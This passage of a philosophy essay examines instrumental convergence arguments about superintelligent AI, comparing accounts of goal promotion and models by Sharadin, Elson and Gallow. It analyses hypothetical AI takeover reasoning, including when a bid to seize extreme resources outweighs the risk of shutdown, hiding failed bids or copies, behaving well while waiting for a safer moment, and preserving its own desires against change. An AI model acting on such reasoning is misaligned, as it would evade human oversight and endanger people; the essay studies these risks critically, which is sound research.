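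Christine Korsgaard argues that all rational agents have reason to value their own capacity for having goals, and tries to derive a commitment to morality from this. Mark Schroeder thinks all practical reasons are instrumental, which seems to leave no room for moral reasons that apply to everybody. He answers that some actions could promote an agent's goals whatever those goals are. Some philosophers say the same about believing what the evidence supports, because accurate beliefs are useful for almost anything.

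All these arguments are controversial, but they show that Bostrom's reasoning is of a familiar kind. His argument differs in tone largely because it concerns different agents. Kant's argument works for people who need help, and a superintelligence might not need any. Rawls's primary goods include income and wealth, which are similar to Bostrom's resources, but the people in Rawls's argument must agree on principles they will all live under. An agent that could take what it wanted would find wealth just as useful but have much less reason to share it.

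### More likely than what?

Most theories of promotion are about probability. They say that an action A promotes a goal G if and only if

pr(G | A) > B,

where pr(G | A) is the probability that the agent achieves the goal given that it does A, and B is some baseline. Bostrom seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of things that "increase the chances" of an agent's goal being realized. The trouble is in saying what the baseline is.

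Schroeder suggests that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. This works well when, for example, you want to stay dry and are already standing under a canopy. Opening your umbrella doesn't promote your goal, because you would stay dry anyway. But suppose someone will give you £1,000 if you do nothing for ten minutes. Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability*, uses this example to show that there can be a reason to do nothing. Schroeder's baseline rules this out, because doing nothing can't make the money more likely than doing nothing does. Elson calls this the problem of the sticky baseline. It arises whenever promoting a goal means making it more likely than some baseline would, because the agent then never has a reason to stay on the baseline.

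Stephen Finlay's baseline is the probability that the agent would achieve the goal without doing the action. Behrends and DiPaolo, in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire*, reply with a case in which Debbie has three buttons in front of her. Buttons A and B would each certainly get her what she wants, and button C would not. She presses A, but if she hadn't, she would have pressed B and got what she wanted anyway. On Finlay's baseline, pressing A therefore did nothing to promote her goal, which is hard to accept because pressing A guaranteed that she would achieve it.

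Eden Lin compares the probability after the action with the probability just before it. Against this, Sharadin describes an academic called Artie who wants tenure and is choosing a publication plan. Artie is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly:

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
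| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Never publish | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

Before Artie chooses, his probability of tenure is the sum of the products, about 0.911. If he publishes sporadically, it falls to 0.75. Lin's account therefore implies that sporadic publication works against his goal, even though it gives him a good chance of tenure and never publishing gives him almost none.

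Whether sporadic publication promotes Artie's goal depends on what he was already likely to do. If we swap the first and last probabilities of adoption, so that he will most likely never publish, his probability of tenure before he chooses is only about 0.095. Sporadic publication now raises it to 0.75 and so promotes his goal, although the plan is no more effective than before.

Elson considers the extreme case, in which Debbie is certain to press A. She is then already certain to get what she wants, so pressing A doesn't raise the probability that she gets it, and her reason to press it disappears. This result is especially awkward for a theory about superintelligence, because an ideal planner that is certain to choose the best available action would never promote its goal by choosing it.

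Elson considers a partial defense of Lin's theory. Debbie may have no reason to press A, but she still has a reason against pressing C, so A is the better choice. Lin is prepared to accept some odd results if the overall theory is good enough. Elson thinks these results are too much to accept, because an agent shouldn't gain or lose reasons as its inclinations change.

Coates, in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion*, proposes another baseline, an outcome's "antecedent intrinsic" probability, which ignores outside interference. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, give the example of a fair die, whose intrinsic probability of landing on three is one in six even if God would make it land on three every time. They think this proposal fails too. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), they conclude that nobody has yet given a satisfactory probabilistic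 account, partly because it is unclear what kind of probability such an account should use.

It matters which kind of probability we use. An umbrella with holes won't keep you dry, but you will probably open it anyway if you haven't noticed the holes. We need the probabilities an AI assigns, which could be wrong, to predict what it will do, but we need the real chances to work out what would serve its goal. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, accept both readings, one about what does promote a goal and the other about what promotes it according to some agent.

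### Promotion as a comparison

Sharadin and Dellsén's way out of the baseline problem is to stop looking for a single baseline. On their view, promotion is contrastive, so an action promotes a goal only as compared with some specified alternative. In terms of probability, doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if

pr(G | A) > pr(G | B).

This handles all three cases. For Debbie, pressing A rather than C promotes her desire, but pressing A rather than B doesn't, because A and B are both sure to work. For Artie, publishing sporadically rather than not at all promotes his goal (0.75 against 0.001), but publishing sporadically rather than regularly doesn't (0.75 against 0.95). His habits don't affect the result, because the formula doesn't include how likely he is to choose either plan. Someone who will be paid for doing nothing has a reason to do nothing rather than something.

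People often don't name an alternative when they say that an action promotes a goal. According to Sharadin and Dellsén, the context then supplies it. If I tell you that buying a ticket promotes your goal of winning the lottery, I mean compared with not buying one.

Elson objects that this doesn't answer the simple question of whether Debbie promoted her desire by pressing A. He also points out that the main argument for the contrastive view is that fixed baselines have failed, so the view would lose much of its appeal if one worked.

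But if the contrastive view is right, instrumental reasons are also comparative, and premise 2 of Sharadin's reconstruction is incomplete until someone specifies what the agent would do instead of acquiring extreme resources.

### Goals that nobody can achieve

Accounts of promotion based on probability, whether contrastive or not, have trouble with goals that can't be achieved. One example is the desire that none of your desires be satisfied. Satisfying it would satisfy one of your desires, which is a contradiction, so its probability is zero whatever you do. Yet Sharadin thinks someone with this desire would have a reason to take a pill that will frustrate half of her other desires, and that no theory based on probability alone can explain why.

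He proposed that an action can also promote a goal by making the world fit it better. If someone's goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99% of them fits that goal better than one in which she has counted half. On the simplest fit-based account, we rank possible worlds by how well they fit the goal, and an action promotes the goal if and only if the resulting world ranks above the world as it was before the action.

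One of Bostrom's own examples, an AI that calculates the decimals of pi, comes close to having an impossible goal. Nobody can calculate *every* decimal, so an AI with that goal would have no chance of achieving it, and on a purely probabilistic account nothing it did could promote the goal. We could treat the AI as having many smaller goals, such as reaching a billion digits, then two billion. But it is more natural to say that the goal is open-ended and that more digits are better. An account of promotion would then need some measure of partial success.

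Fit alone doesn't work either, because it doesn't account for probability. If you want $100, buying a $1 lottery ticket makes getting it more likely, but you will most likely lose and end up a dollar further from your goal. Sharadin therefore suggested at first that an action promotes a goal if it improves either the fit or the probability.

Working with Dellsén, he later gave up this either-or account because it implies that two bad trades promote a desire. Suppose Annie wants 100 chocolate bars and has 49. She could swap them all for one ticket in a hundred-ticket lottery with a prize of 100 bars. The swap would raise her probability of getting all 100 bars from zero to 1%, so the account implies that it promotes her desire. Now suppose she has no chocolate but holds 49 of the tickets, and could swap them all for one bar. This swap would improve the fit, so the account implies that it promotes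 her desire too.

Their solution combines the two measures. They score each possible outcome from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the goal, multiply each score by the probability of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

EF(A, G) = Σ pr(o | A) × F(o, G).

EF is the expected fit of action A with goal G, and F(o, G) is the score for outcome o. Doing A rather than B promotes the goal if and only if A has the higher expected fit, and the difference can measure how much A promotes it. If Annie's score rises evenly with the number of bars, each trade would lower the expected fit from 0.49 to 0.01, so neither promotes her desire.

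DiPaolo and Behrends doubt that desires that are impossible to satisfy give anyone reasons. In one example they discuss, a woman who wants to live forever is offered a pill that will give her another thousand years. She seems to have a reason to take it. But she probably also wants another thousand years, and that desire, which she *can* satisfy, is enough to explain the reason. Without that desire, they say, it is no longer obvious that she has a reason. They recommend checking for related desires before concluding that the impossible one provides the reason.

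Sharadin (2016), in *Checking the Neighborhood*, accepts the advice but thinks the same problem arises elsewhere. Suppose the woman who wants none of her desires satisfied also wants fewer of them satisfied. The obvious explanation is that she wants none satisfied, so the impossible desire gives her a reason to have the achievable one. If all reasons come from promotion, having the achievable desire must promote the satisfaction of the impossible one. But it can't do so by making that satisfaction more likely, because the probability is always zero.

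The reply assumes that she needs a reason to have the achievable desire and that this reason works the same way as a reason to act. Sharadin and Dellsén acknowledge that both assumptions are contentious. Elson suggests that the two desires could instead have a common source, such as a religious conviction that satisfying desires is bad.

Elson also looks for impossible goals that have no achievable goal close to them. Suppose your greatest wish is to visit another star, and you know you never will. Taking the lift to the top of a tall building may bring you a few hundred feet closer to one, but it seems clear that your wish gives you no reason at all to take the lift.

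This is a strong example. I think defenders of fit can best respond that being slightly closer to a star is no improvement by the standards of someone who wants to visit it, while more digits of pi are an improvement by the standards of an AI that wants as many as possible. What counts as partial success then depends on what the agent cares about, not on how closely one world resembles another. Sharadin and Dellsén leave room for this, since they allow two agents with the same goal to score the same outcome differently. But a score that reflects how much an agent cares about each outcome is already very like a utility function.

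### Minimal probabilism

Elson's own theory, minimal probabilism, still defines promotion in terms of probability but sets the baseline as low as possible. On this view, an action promotes a goal if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have made the goal less likely.

Whether pressing A promotes Debbie's desire then depends on what she can do. If she can press C, it does, even if she would never have chosen C. If C is locked in a glass case, she will get what she wants whatever she does, and pressing either of the other buttons does not promote her desire.

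The drawback is that almost everything promotes something. Elson imagines having $10,000 and wanting $20,000 in ten years' time. His options, with the probability of reaching the target, are:

- invest all the money (0.7)
- put it all in a savings account (0.3)
- do nothing (0.1)
- give half of it to charity (0.05)
- give all of it to charity (0.01)

Every option except the last promotes the goal, so wanting to double your money gives you some reason to give half of it away. Elson accepts this. A person who did so could offer the weak defence that he hadn't given away everything. The reason is easier to see if he also wants above all to appear on his old college's list of donors. Giving half or all of his money would put him on the list, so his desire for money favours giving half.

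Sharadin suggests in a footnote that Elson's minimal probabilism would also undermine the risk argument, because pursuing extreme resources won't typically outrank everything else a superintelligence could do. But on Elson's view, it would only have to outrank the agent's *worst* option, and for most goals it probably would. Premise 2 of the reconstruction is therefore easy to satisfy. The conclusion is correspondingly weak, since the agent could have the same sort of reason to acquire extreme resources as the saver has to give away half his savings.

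Elson also notes that we could drop the baseline and rank an agent's options by how likely each makes the goal. When only one goal is involved, he says, this ranking is enough to determine what the agent has most reason to do. The probabilistic theories differ on how far down the ranking an action still counts as promoting the goal, but they are all consistent with ranking investing the money above putting it in a savings account.

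When predicting what an agent will do, how its options rank matters more than which of them count as promoting its goal. The repeated failure of baselines is therefore less of a problem for the risk argument than it first appears. A harder problem is that a ranking needs a list of options, and the usual risk argument doesn't include one.

### Could the argument do without promotion?

Some theories of instrumental rationality are not about promotion. Korsgaard defends Kant's principle that anyone who wills an end must, if rational, also will the indispensable means to it. John Broome proposes a similar requirement. Roughly, if you intend an end, and believe that some means is necessary for it and that you won't take that means unless you intend to, rationality requires you to intend the means. Neither principle involves raising probabilities, so neither needs a baseline.

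Another alternative is the decision-theoretic rule of maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The theories come apart when a means is helpful but not necessary. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a parcel by noon. It has a 90% chance of succeeding by bicycle, 95% by van and 97% by drone. If it stays where it is, the parcel won't arrive. Here is what each theory implies about using the van:

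| Theory | Implication |
|---|---|
| Promotion, with doing nothing as the baseline | The robot has a reason to use the van. |
| Contrastive promotion | It has a reason to use the van rather than the bicycle, but not rather than the drone. |
| Minimal probabilism | It has a reason to use the van, and also a reason to use the bicycle. |
| Necessary means | It must use one of the three, and the van will do. |
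| Expected utility | It must use the drone. |

If the robot also cares about costs, it weighs them against better odds of success when it calculates expected utility. If the drone is unavailable and a successful delivery is worth 100, the bicycle, which costs nothing, has an expected utility of 90. If using the van costs the equivalent of 2, its expected utility is 93 and the robot must use it. If the van costs 8, its expected utility is 87 and the robot must cycle.

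A requirement to take necessary means can't support much instrumental convergence on its own. It covers staying switched on when the task can't be done otherwise, but not acquiring a spare battery that would make success slightly more likely. Most items on Bostrom's and Omohundro's lists are more like the spare battery, helpful but not necessary. On the wide-scope reading, the agent could also satisfy the requirement by giving up the goal.

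Expected utility suits the risk argument much better. It handles partial success, so an AI whose goal is to have as many digits of pi as possible is no longer a puzzle. Sharadin and Dellsén modelled expected fit on it, replacing utility with fit. Sharadin also goes too far in saying that convergence arguments *need* an account of promotion, because someone could claim instead that, for most utility functions, acquiring resources has a higher expected utility than the alternatives. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about which actions are optimal, and Tarsney also works with expected utility.

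But the claim is harder to establish when it is stated in terms of expected utility. Promotionalism requires only that an agent have some reason, however slight, to acquire extreme resources, whereas expected utility requires that acquiring them be the agent's best option, given the drawbacks and the risk of failure. Anyone who makes the stronger claim must therefore specify the agent's other options, including acquiring fewer resources.

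## Do almost all goals favour extreme resources over moderate ones?

Many goals don't favour extreme resources over moderate ones, and Sharadin thinks this defeats Bostrom's case for dangerous convergence. Almost any agent does better with vast resources than with none, but most agents could also settle for a moderate amount, and the case looks much weaker once the comparison includes that option.

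### Brett and the poison

Sharadin gives an example of how an argument can mislead by leaving out the alternative. Suppose someone tells you that a man called Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants. This sounds like a good reason to avoid Brett. When you ask why, you are told that Brett is more likely to get what he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This is true of almost any goal except dying, but it would make Brett dangerous only if poison were his only other food.

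On the contrastive view that Sharadin and Dellsén defend, "Brett has a reason to eat people" is short for the claim that he has a reason to eat people rather than do something else, and it is harmless once that alternative is specified. The claim that acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal also needs a specified alternative.

Bostrom does sometimes include the alternative. In his passage on the decimals of pi, the AI turns on humanity when it expects more decimals from destroying it than from continuing to cooperate. An AI might really have both options. However, the passage describes only one goal, in a situation where violence happens to serve that goal. Leaving out the alternative is a problem when Bostrom makes the general claim that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence without serious rivals to seek unlimited resources.

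### None, moderate and extreme

Sharadin tries two ways of completing the claim about resources:

| Comparison | Does it hold for almost all goals? | Would it be dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme resources rather than none | Very plausibly | Only where the agent has no other option |
| Extreme resources rather than moderate ones | No | Yes, if humans are safe only when the agent takes a moderate amount |

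The risk argument needs one comparison that is both true of almost all goals and dangerous, and he sees no reason to expect one.

He adds that, if the first comparison were the source of the danger, we could protect ourselves by giving every agent, including every AI, a basic income, so that none would have to choose between extreme resources and nothing. His point is that a threat to humanity's existence shouldn't be so easy to remove; he isn't proposing this as a safety policy.

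An AI given a basic income could still choose extreme resources over moderate ones, so the dispute is about that comparison.

### Easy goals and humble goals

Sharadin's first counterexample is his goal of buying a stick of gum right now at the corner store. He says he is just as likely to achieve it with $1 as with $1 million. Goals like this are easy, in that a small amount of resources is enough. Other goals, such as being middle class, are humble, and extreme wealth would defeat them.

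The gum example depends on the words "right now". Without them, a million dollars would help a little, because a millionaire could still buy gum if the price had gone up, or send somebody to find it elsewhere if the shop were shut. But if someone wants gum right now, setting out to make a million dollars first would only delay them.

Humble goals are less safe than they look, because a limit on what an agent owns needn't limit what it controls. An agent that wants to be middle class has a reason not to get rich, but it may have a reason to gain influence over the government that sets its taxes. Sharadin says his argument also applies, with suitable changes, to extreme power and influence, but he would need different examples.

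He also tests the claim on a simple fit-based account of promotion, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it better. If he has a million dollars and gains one more, the world doesn't match his goal of buying gum any better. Likewise, if an AI wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, owning a great deal doesn't in itself make the world match that goal better. He concludes that acquiring extreme resources improves the fit only if the goal itself involves having them.

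This argument would also imply that someone with the sand-counting goal has no reason to walk to the beach, since the walk doesn't make the world match the goal either. Yet anyone with that goal does have a reason to go there. A fit-based account can explain this by including later effects, since the walk leads to more counted grains. But extra resources could lead to more counted grains too. Sharadin accepts that they could make a complete count more likely, but replies that anyone who treats this as promotion is relying on probability again, and so needs a comparison. The fit-based version therefore adds little to the contrastive one.

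### An argument that stays neutral about goals

Orthogonality makes the problem worse for Bostrom. He wants to show that superintelligent agents are worrying without assuming anything about what they want. If they could want almost anything, some could have easy or modest goals, so he can't assume that their goals require extreme resources. As Sharadin puts it, the argument was meant to show that agents whose goals don't look dangerous can still have dangerous *reasons*. If it works only for goals that require vast resources, the danger comes from the goals instead.

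A referee suggested to him that most of the goals we can *expect* a superintelligence to have might require extreme resources, even if many possible goals don't. He answers that nobody has given a reason to believe this, and that picking at random from all possible goals doesn't support it. He also objects that Bostrom can't rely on expectations about an AI's goals while claiming to be neutral about them.

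The charge of inconsistency counts against Bostrom's general claim, but the longer versions of the risk argument don't have to be neutral about goals. They already include a premise about how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and their defenders could add evidence about what builders are likely to aim for. A company might well want an AI that earns as much money or discovers as many drugs as possible. Neither thesis provides this evidence, so the defenders would need to supply it.

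An agent can also have many goals, and according to promotionalism, it has a reason to do whatever promotes any one of them. Suppose an AI has 20 goals, each with an independent 5% chance of favouring extreme resources. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. These figures are invented, but they show that agents with at least one dangerous goal could be common even if such goals are rare. The AI's other goals might still count against acting on the dangerous one.

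### Having resources and trying to get them

Bostrom's own examples are mostly open-ended goals, such as calculating the decimals of pi. It seems obvious that an AI with this goal could always use more computers. Sharadin has two replies.

The first grants that extreme resources promote open-ended goals, so an AI with such a goal would be frightening. But Bostrom's conclusion is about superintelligent agents in general. To reach it, he would have to show that open-ended goals are common enough among them, for example by arguing that most possible goals are open-ended, and he hasn't.

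The second reply is that *having* extreme resources may be better than having moderate ones even though *trying to get* them is worse. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme resources is harder and more complicated, and it may fail more devastatingly than a modest plan could. An AI that tries to seize a country's power stations might be switched off, which is unlikely to happen to one that rents a few more servers.

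That is a good distinction, but he applies it by asking which course makes the agent more likely to *satisfy* its goal. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible can never fully satisfy its goal, so we need to ask how many digits it can expect and how much it cares about them.

Suppose moderate resources would yield one trillion digits. A successful bid for extreme resources would yield 1,000 trillion, and a failed bid would yield none. If the AI values every digit equally, it would make the bid whenever the chance of success was more than 0.1%.

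Now suppose each further digit matters less to the AI. If it scores an outcome of *n* trillion digits as *n*/(*n* + 1), moderate resources give a score of 0.5 and extreme resources a score of about 0.999. The bid then needs slightly more than a 50% chance of success to be worth making. Both goals are open-ended, because more digits are always better, but the second makes the AI far more cautious. *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, similarly suggests that risk-averse preferences are among those that don't lend themselves to ambitious investments.

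Technology also changes how hard it is to get resources. Bostrom points out that once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, it could colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one that works. Even resources of marginal value might then be worth collecting. He accepts that this may not hold for agents that lack the technology or face rivals of similar power.

Sharadin's second reply is therefore most convincing for an AI that people could still stop, because such an AI has a lot to lose from a failed attempt to expand. By the time it can expand with little effort or risk to itself, people may no longer be able to stop it.

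### Never quite certain of success

Bostrom argues that even easy goals could be demanding. Suppose we try to limit an AI by telling it to make exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, and any more would spoil the result. But it can't be completely sure it has succeeded. It might have miscounted, some of the clips might be faulty, or its memory of making them might be false. So it recounts and inspects them, then builds more computers to look for mistakes it hasn't thought of. As long as the AI gives some probability to having failed, it may always expect to do slightly better by carrying on than stopping.

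*Superintelligence 12* summarises the argument with a target of just ten paperclips, which doesn't change the reasoning. Bostrom also considers accepting anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, but replies that the AI still couldn't be certain it had hit that range.

This comparison between doing something and doing nothing seems as harmless as the one between extreme resources and none, but it is more worrying when repeated. If every additional check raises the probability of success, then a million checks give a higher probability than one. A series of small steps, each better than stopping, could therefore take an agent from moderate resources to extreme ones. Sharadin's comparison of moderate and extreme amounts doesn't rule this out, because he assumes that for many goals the steps stop helping at some point.

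For some goals, extra resources do stop helping. Checking raises the chance of success only if the AI can still correct a mistake. If its goal is to have a million paperclips in a warehouse at noon today, nothing it does this afternoon can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep counting them unless it also wants to know the result. The same is true of the gum goal, since buying gum tomorrow wouldn't achieve it. *Superintelligence 12* similarly notes that short time horizons, and goals that take few resources to achieve, should make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task.

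A goal without a deadline doesn't have this protection. Even so, an AI could go on recounting paperclips indefinitely with one camera and a small computer. It would have a reason to take over a planet only if the extra resources revealed mistakes that recounting would miss, or prevented losses that a locked warehouse wouldn't. Bostrom could fairly reply that a superintelligence might think of such mistakes and losses even if we can't.

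A different approach is to change how the AI makes decisions, so that it stops at the first plan it finds with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. If a plan using extreme resources and one using moderate resources both passed this test, the AI would have no reason to prefer either. Bostrom objects that the first plan it thinks of might therefore be the most extreme. He says it is much easier to think you have solved this problem than to solve it, though he doesn't claim that it has no solution.

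### When is a bid for more worth the risk?

We can combine Bostrom's point about uncertainty with Sharadin's point about failed attempts. Suppose an AI with a limited goal has a 0.990 chance of achieving it with moderate resources. If it tries to get extreme resources and succeeds, the chance rises to 0.999. If the attempt fails, perhaps because people discover it and shut down most of the AI's equipment, the chance falls to 0.5.

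Let *f* be the probability that the bid fails. The AI's chance of achieving its goal if it makes the bid is

0.999(1 − *f*) + 0.5*f* = 0.999 − 0.499*f*.

This is greater than 0.990 only if *f* is less than 0.009/0.499, or about 1.8%. The bid is therefore worth making with a 1% risk of failure but not with a 5% risk, even though the AI would be better off if it could have the extra resources without the risk.

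So an AI can have good reason to take no further action even if it isn't certain that it has met its goal. Bostrom's argument assumes that further action has no downside by the standard of the AI's goal. He acknowledges this in a footnote about an AI that wants 32 paperclips. That AI keeps testing the paperclips only if no alternative has a higher expected utility.

A superintelligence would be less likely to fail in its bid, but its abilities would affect the other figures too:

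| Case | Moderate resources | Successful bid | Failed bid | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Better at the task itself | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.18% |
| Better at recovering from a failed bid | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 47% |
| A failed bid does no harm | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.990 | Any risk short of certain failure |

In the second row, the AI's greater skill makes it ten times less likely to fail at its task, with either level of resources. It therefore has less to gain from the bid, and the highest risk worth taking also falls by a factor of ten. If its skill also cuts the risk of a failed bid by a factor of ten, from 3% to 0.3%, the bid is still not worth making. When the harm from a failed bid is unchanged, greater ability makes a bid more attractive only if it reduces the risk of failure by a larger factor than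 it reduces the potential gain.

The third and fourth rows are more worrying. An AI that could hide a failed attempt, or had copies of itself in places nobody knew about, might lose very little by trying. An AI could reach the fourth row by finishing the task first and bidding afterwards, if a failed bid couldn't undo the work and a successful one could still correct a mistake. But it would still have something to lose if people could respond to a failed bid by melting down the paperclips.

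The calculation also assumes that the AI can't delay its bid. An AI that faces a 3% risk of failure today may expect the risk to fall below 1.8% next year, which would give it a reason to wait and to behave well in the meantime. The example also doesn't show whether an AI's actual chance of failure is above or below any of these thresholds. That chance depends on the AI's abilities and on our defences, which we can't work out from a theory of promotion.

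### How much do weak reasons matter?

In the original example, even a risk-free bid would raise the chance of success by less than one percentage point. Sharadin suspects that such reasons are usually very weak, and describes a companion paper, *How Strong Are The Instrumental Reasons to Destroy Humanity?* (2024), as arguing that they may even be as weak as a reason can be. This is plausible for limited goals, but an AI that values every digit of pi equally has a strong reason to seek extreme resources if they would give it a thousand times as many digits.

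He also says that, even in dangerous situations, agents will probably have strong reasons to acquire moderate resources, and he leaves open which way the balance of reasons would tip. On his own contrastive view, though, a reason to acquire moderate resources must favour them over some alternative. Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of success with no resources, 0.990 with moderate resources and 0.999 with extreme ones, and that it could acquire extreme resources without any risk. It has a strong reason to choose moderate resources over none and only a weak reason to choose extreme resources over moderate ones, but extreme resources are still its best option. It would stop at moderate resources only if it had a reason to choose them over extreme ones, such as the risk of a failed bid or some other goal.

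People usually have many reasons not to pursue a single goal to extremes. Someone who has bought gum might be slightly surer that it was gum if she had a laboratory test it, but she has other uses for her time and money. An AI whose only goal was to have the gum wouldn't have those other concerns, so it might have the gum tested for a reason we would find ridiculous.

Because the reason is so weak, even a slight concern for something else could also outweigh it. Suppose an AI has checked its paperclips so thoroughly that it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a billion, and that taking over the world would remove this last doubt but harm people. The AI would refrain if it gave avoiding that harm more than a billionth of the weight it gave its paperclips. The orthogonality thesis allows for both an AI with that much concern for people and an AI with none.

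## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals could be anything?

Even if we have no idea what a superintelligence would want, we can ask which choices would serve most of the goals it might have. Two philosophers have studied this question mathematically and drawn rather different lessons. In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), J. Dmitri Gallow finds a few predictable tendencies but thinks they do little to show that catastrophe is the default outcome. Tarsney, writing a year later, defends the idea that agents with unknown goals will tend to choose power, but shows that it often yields no prediction.

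Gallow and Tarsney both treat the agent's goals as a random draw. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which goals are possible. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, but he thinks it is fair to wonder whether an AI trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task, and whether an intelligent system needs to want anything. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random either.

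### Drawing Sia's desires at random

Gallow calls his imaginary superintelligence Sia. A "world", in his sense, is a complete way that history could go, and Sia's desires give each world a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies her. She chooses the act with the highest expected utility. We don't know her numbers, but Gallow makes three assumptions about them:

- Our best estimate is the same for every world. He calls it μ.
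- Each world is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

He also lets Sia care about which act she performs, not only about its results. He calls a decision grand-world if the description of each world includes her choice, so that no world could result from two different acts, and small-world if at least one world could. Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions. If Sia mostly wants to calculate digits of pi and could take a break to repurpose humanity's atoms, we shouldn't assume in advance that she has no objection to the break.

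In a grand-world decision, every act is the single best choice for infinitely many of the desires Sia could have. Instrumental convergence allows for exceptions, so Gallow considers how probable it is that Sia's desires would favor each act.

His central result is that, for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. One way to see why is to pair each set of desires with its mirror image, in which each world that was valued some amount above μ is valued the same amount below it. The mirror image is just as likely as the original and reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, so the two preferences are equally likely.

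It follows that no act in a one-off decision has more than a 50% chance of being the single best, because the best act must beat every rival, and each act has only an even chance of beating any one rival. Gallow also proves that in a grand-world decision with *n* acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act, which is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten.

Between those limits, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. To show this, Gallow also assumes that the number for each world comes from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected utility of an act with an uncertain result is an average over several worlds, so it tends to be middling. An act with a certain result is more often very good or very bad by Sia's standards, and she chooses it when it is very good.

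In Gallow's illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The figures would be the same if the first act led to one world for certain, the second to a coin toss between two worlds, and the third to an even draw from four. Each would be 33% if Sia had no bias towards acts that leave less to chance, so the bias is small. Gallow doubts that it favours the items on Bostrom's list. Enhancing her own mind, for example, could leave more to chance, because a cleverer Sia may make choices that she can't foresee now.

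### Keeping desires and keeping options open

The effects can be much larger when an early choice affects later ones. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that will lead her to choose *a*. If she cares only about the prize, there is a 50% chance that she prefers *b* and so keeps her desires. Otherwise she prefers *a* and can get it either way. If she settles such ties by tossing a coin, she keeps her desires 75% of the time overall.

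If Sia also cares about whether her desires change, she compares three worlds: *a* with changed desires, *a* with her present desires, and *b* with her present desires. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of the last two. If all three values come independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time. Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, although he doesn't claim that Sia would choose it in every decision. He assumes that she judges the future by her present desires, and the timing problem calls that assumption into question.

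He also finds that Sia tends to choose acts that give her more choices later. In a game he calls Take or Wait, she sees a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and she must end up with one, nine of her ten possible plans begin with waiting. If all ten plans are equally likely to be best, she waits on the first day 90% of the time. With a hundred prizes, she waits 99% of the time.

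This holds for two kinds of planner. A resolute agent picks the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first move accordingly. Gallow shows the difference with a story about an infallible predictor, which gave Sia 100 paperclips yesterday if it foresaw that she would hand one back at the end. He assumes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, so she would hand one back only if she didn't yet know the prediction. A resolute Sia plans to hand one back, does so even after hearing the prediction, and ends up with 99. A sophisticated Sia predicts that she wouldn't hand one back after hearing the prediction, so she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing it, hands one back, and ends up with nine.

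In Take or Wait, a resolute Sia waits because most plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated Sia waits because today's prize is unlikely to be better than the best of the others.

Gallow warns that keeping more choices open can mean risking death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a resolute Sia is much more likely to play.

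The example depends on the rule that the game ends when Sia plays safe, which leaves her nothing further to choose. If the safe option let her choose among nine ways to spend her life, and she cared only about how things turned out, she would play roulette only if she preferred death to all nine. The chance of that is 10% if each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite. Roulette attracts her in Gallow's version because a surviving agent has nothing left to do except play again, and because living through a round counts as a different world from never having played.

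### Plans and first moves

A critic commenting on the draft that Gallow posted online in 2023 objected that even odds between any two *plans* don't imply even odds between first moves. The two-door example shows that the critic is right. Its agents have three plans, one for each outcome, and each plan has an even chance of beating any other. But two of the three plans begin with the wide door, so two thirds of agents take it.

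The critic also complained that none of Gallow's models contains anything like gathering resources or improving technology. He proposed a model in which an agent could first improve its technology and then make larger changes to the world, and he expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow wasn't at all confident about what would happen. More plans might begin by increasing the agent's power, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

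A small version of the critic's model shows how much depends on the details. A robot on a straight track has ten days and cares only about where it ends up. Each day it can move one metre in either direction or stay put. It can also spend the first day on an upgrade that lets it move in ten-metre steps from then on. The robot can reach 21 places without the upgrade and 19 with it, including three that it can reach either way.

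| After the upgrade | How the robot values places | Upgrade is strictly better |
|---|---|---|
| Only ten-metre steps | Each place independently of the rest | 43% of the time |
| Ten-metre and one-metre steps | Each place independently of the rest | 85% of the time |
| Only ten-metre steps | The further in one direction, the better | Always |

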